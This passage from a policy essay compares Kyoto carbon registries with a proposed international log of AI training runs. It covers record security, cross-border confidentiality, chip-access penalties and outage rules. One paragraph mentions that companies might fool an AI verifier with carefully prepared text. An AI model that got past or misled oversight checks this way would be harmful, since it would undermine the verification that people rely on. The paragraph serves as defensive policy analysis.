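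Many safeguards from the carbon registries would still be useful, but some of them protect a record only from changes:

| Safeguard | If an intruder alters a record | If an intruder copies it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted links and certificates | Protects messages on their way to the log | Protects messages on their way to the log |
| Second login step | Makes a stolen password insufficient | Makes a stolen password insufficient |
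| Approval by a second person | Can prevent the change | Helps only if the rule also covers searches and downloads |
| Nightly reconciliation | Reveals the difference between two databases | No help, because both databases stay the same |
| Waiting period | Gives the owner time to object | No help, because reading takes seconds |
| Freezing accounts after an attack | Limits the damage | Can't recover what the intruder already has |

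The European registry's four-day wait protects only against theft by transfer. Someone could copy a file from an AI registry without requesting a transfer, and the owner would still have the original. Serial numbers wouldn't help either, because nobody can trace or return a secret the way a court can order the return of a stolen allowance.

The best protection is to store less in any one place. A break-in at the French registry would expose French companies' detailed files, while a break-in at the central log would expose short records from every country. A registry could also limit how many files an employee can open in a day and record every search. Some information becomes less sensitive with time. A company's plans for next year, for example, lose much of their value to a competitor once the company releases the model.

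Sharing records between countries makes them harder to protect. When the log sends the details of a French run to the Norwegian registry, their safety depends on Norway's security. A badly protected registry could reveal foreign companies' plans, and the host government could read them without hacking anything. American officials would presumably object to sending even a short record to a Chinese registry, given the accusations of AI theft described in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026).

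Some researchers hope to check sensitive files without showing them to the other side. *Verification for International AI Governance* proposes a jointly verified data centre that would run calculations on private data. IFP describes a related idea, in which an AI system that both sides trust reads a company's records, reports only whether the company has broken the agreement, and then has its memory wiped. The company might be able to trick the system with carefully prepared text, so IFP would combine this check with other methods. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on this kind of technical verification.

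IFP warns that some verification equipment gives spies and disloyal staff more ways into a data centre, so the most easily verified data centre and the most secure one may have to be separate facilities. A log that only received reports would avoid this risk because it would need no devices next to the chips, but its operators would have to take the reports largely on trust.

### What a dishonest state could lose

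As under Kyoto, a suspended state should stay connected to the log. If the log's administrator disconnected a government's registry to punish false reports, the government would no longer have to report, which may be what it wanted, so the penalty has to be the loss of something else.

In the published proposals, the closest AI equivalent to a Kyoto suspension is losing access to advanced chips. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would reserve these chips for countries with certified regulation, so a country that lost its certificate would lose access. Belfield notes that each item on the international control list for nuclear exports has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. Most countries that lost access would therefore have no other supplier.

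Kyoto's log could block a suspended state's next transfer in the carbon market, whereas a ban on chip imports would hurt gradually, because the chips a state already has would keep working while other countries bought newer ones. Exporters would also lose sales. The threat works only if a state that reports honestly can buy the chips. China gains little by reporting if the United States restricts sales whatever China reports, and the United States gives up its leverage if it sells the chips without asking for reports.

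Recent American policy has done some of both. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* says that the United States eased controls on some AI chips, including Nvidia's H200, while remaining strict about the most advanced ones. Chip controls were absent from the talks at that summit, partly because China was in less of a hurry to get relief from them as it built up its own industry, according to MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026). IFP still puts American access to AI computing power at about ten times China's, so chips probably remain a real incentive for China, though a shrinking one. (IFP wants tighter export controls and has an interest in stressing how well they work.)

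A threat to cut off chip supplies would have almost no force against the United States. Other countries could hardly stop American chip designers from supplying American companies. Taiwan and the Netherlands have some leverage, because Taiwan makes most of the chips and a Dutch company makes essential equipment, but using it would mean confronting a much larger ally over a reporting rule.

Scher and colleagues would offer countries that join their treaty security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and would use economic sanctions where those weren't enough. The United States and China, where most frontier AI development takes place, would be the first members of the council that governs the agreement. If the council needed both countries' votes to impose a penalty, each would probably block penalties against itself. Baker and colleagues want several parties to approve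 any enforcement action taken through verification technology, to prevent abuse. That would stop one government from switching off another's chips on a pretext, but it would also make it easier for an ally to block a justified penalty.

### If the United States or China stays out

Without the United States, the log would lose the reports on most of the largest runs and the sales records of the leading chip designers, which are among the best evidence about hidden runs elsewhere. Information about some American models would still be available, because companies that sell them in Europe have to notify the Commission. Without China, the log would lose China's reports, but American sales records and foreign data centres could still reveal part of what Chinese companies were doing.

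A rival's refusal to join would harm an agreement to stop training more than it would harm a reporting system. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if only those two countries paused, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Goldstein also thinks a worldwide pause can't be achieved without China. A country that reports its runs doesn't have to slow down, so it loses less if a rival refuses to join. It does lose confidentiality, and its companies could reasonably ask why they should reveal their plans when their competitors do not.

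The United States and China have started with a smaller step. In September 2026, they agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November. Neither account mentions notices of training runs. The channel could carry such notices later, in which case the two states would be exchanging declarations without a central log.

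### Stopping or continuing during an outage

If training required approval, a rule like Kyoto's would stop any run from starting, or perhaps even continuing, while the log was down. Alternatively, companies could file reports with their national registry and carry on, and the log would check the reports afterwards.

How risky it is to continue depends on the threshold. With 30,000 chips at the speed and utilisation used earlier, a company could start from nothing and reach each limit in roughly these times:

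| Limit | Time to reach it |
|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP, above which MIRI's draft treaty bans training | 23 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold | 9.6 days |
| 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California and New York | 96 days |

If the log were down for three days, a company could complete a training run three times the size of MIRI's limit before anyone checked. In that time, it would do less than a third of the computation needed to reach the EU's threshold. An outage of a few days would therefore be serious for a treaty that bans fairly small runs, but mostly an inconvenience for a system that collects reports of large ones.

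Stopping has a definite cost. Three days without work on 30,000 chips wastes:

30,000 × 72 hours = 2.16 million chip-hours

A company can save its progress and resume later, so an outage of the log would delay training but not destroy the model. The larger danger is that anyone who could take the log offline could halt training in every participating country. A hostile government might find that more useful than the information in the log, especially if its own developers were outside the system.

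If runs may continue while a registry is down, a government that wanted to hide a run could claim its registry had failed, then supply a convenient report when the run was over. Companies that rent chips abroad could guard against this by sending a fingerprint of their report to the host country's registry on the day they file it at home. If a French company rented chips in Norway, the Norwegian registry would have proof of when the company filed, even if the French registry really was down. For a run in France on French-owned chips, the company could send the fingerprint to any other country's registry.

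A regulator can still act when it checks a run late. Belfield wants governments to halt runs that companies failed to report, and possibly to penalise the developer and the data centre. After an outage, a national regulator could do the same to a run that broke the rules, as long as it was still under way. For thresholds of 10^25 and above, companies should be able to continue during an outage if they have filed in their home country, and the log should check the backlog as soon as it is back online. A ban at 10^24 would need a stricter rule, such as letting approved runs continue while new ones wait, and a second copy of the log in another country to keep the wait short.
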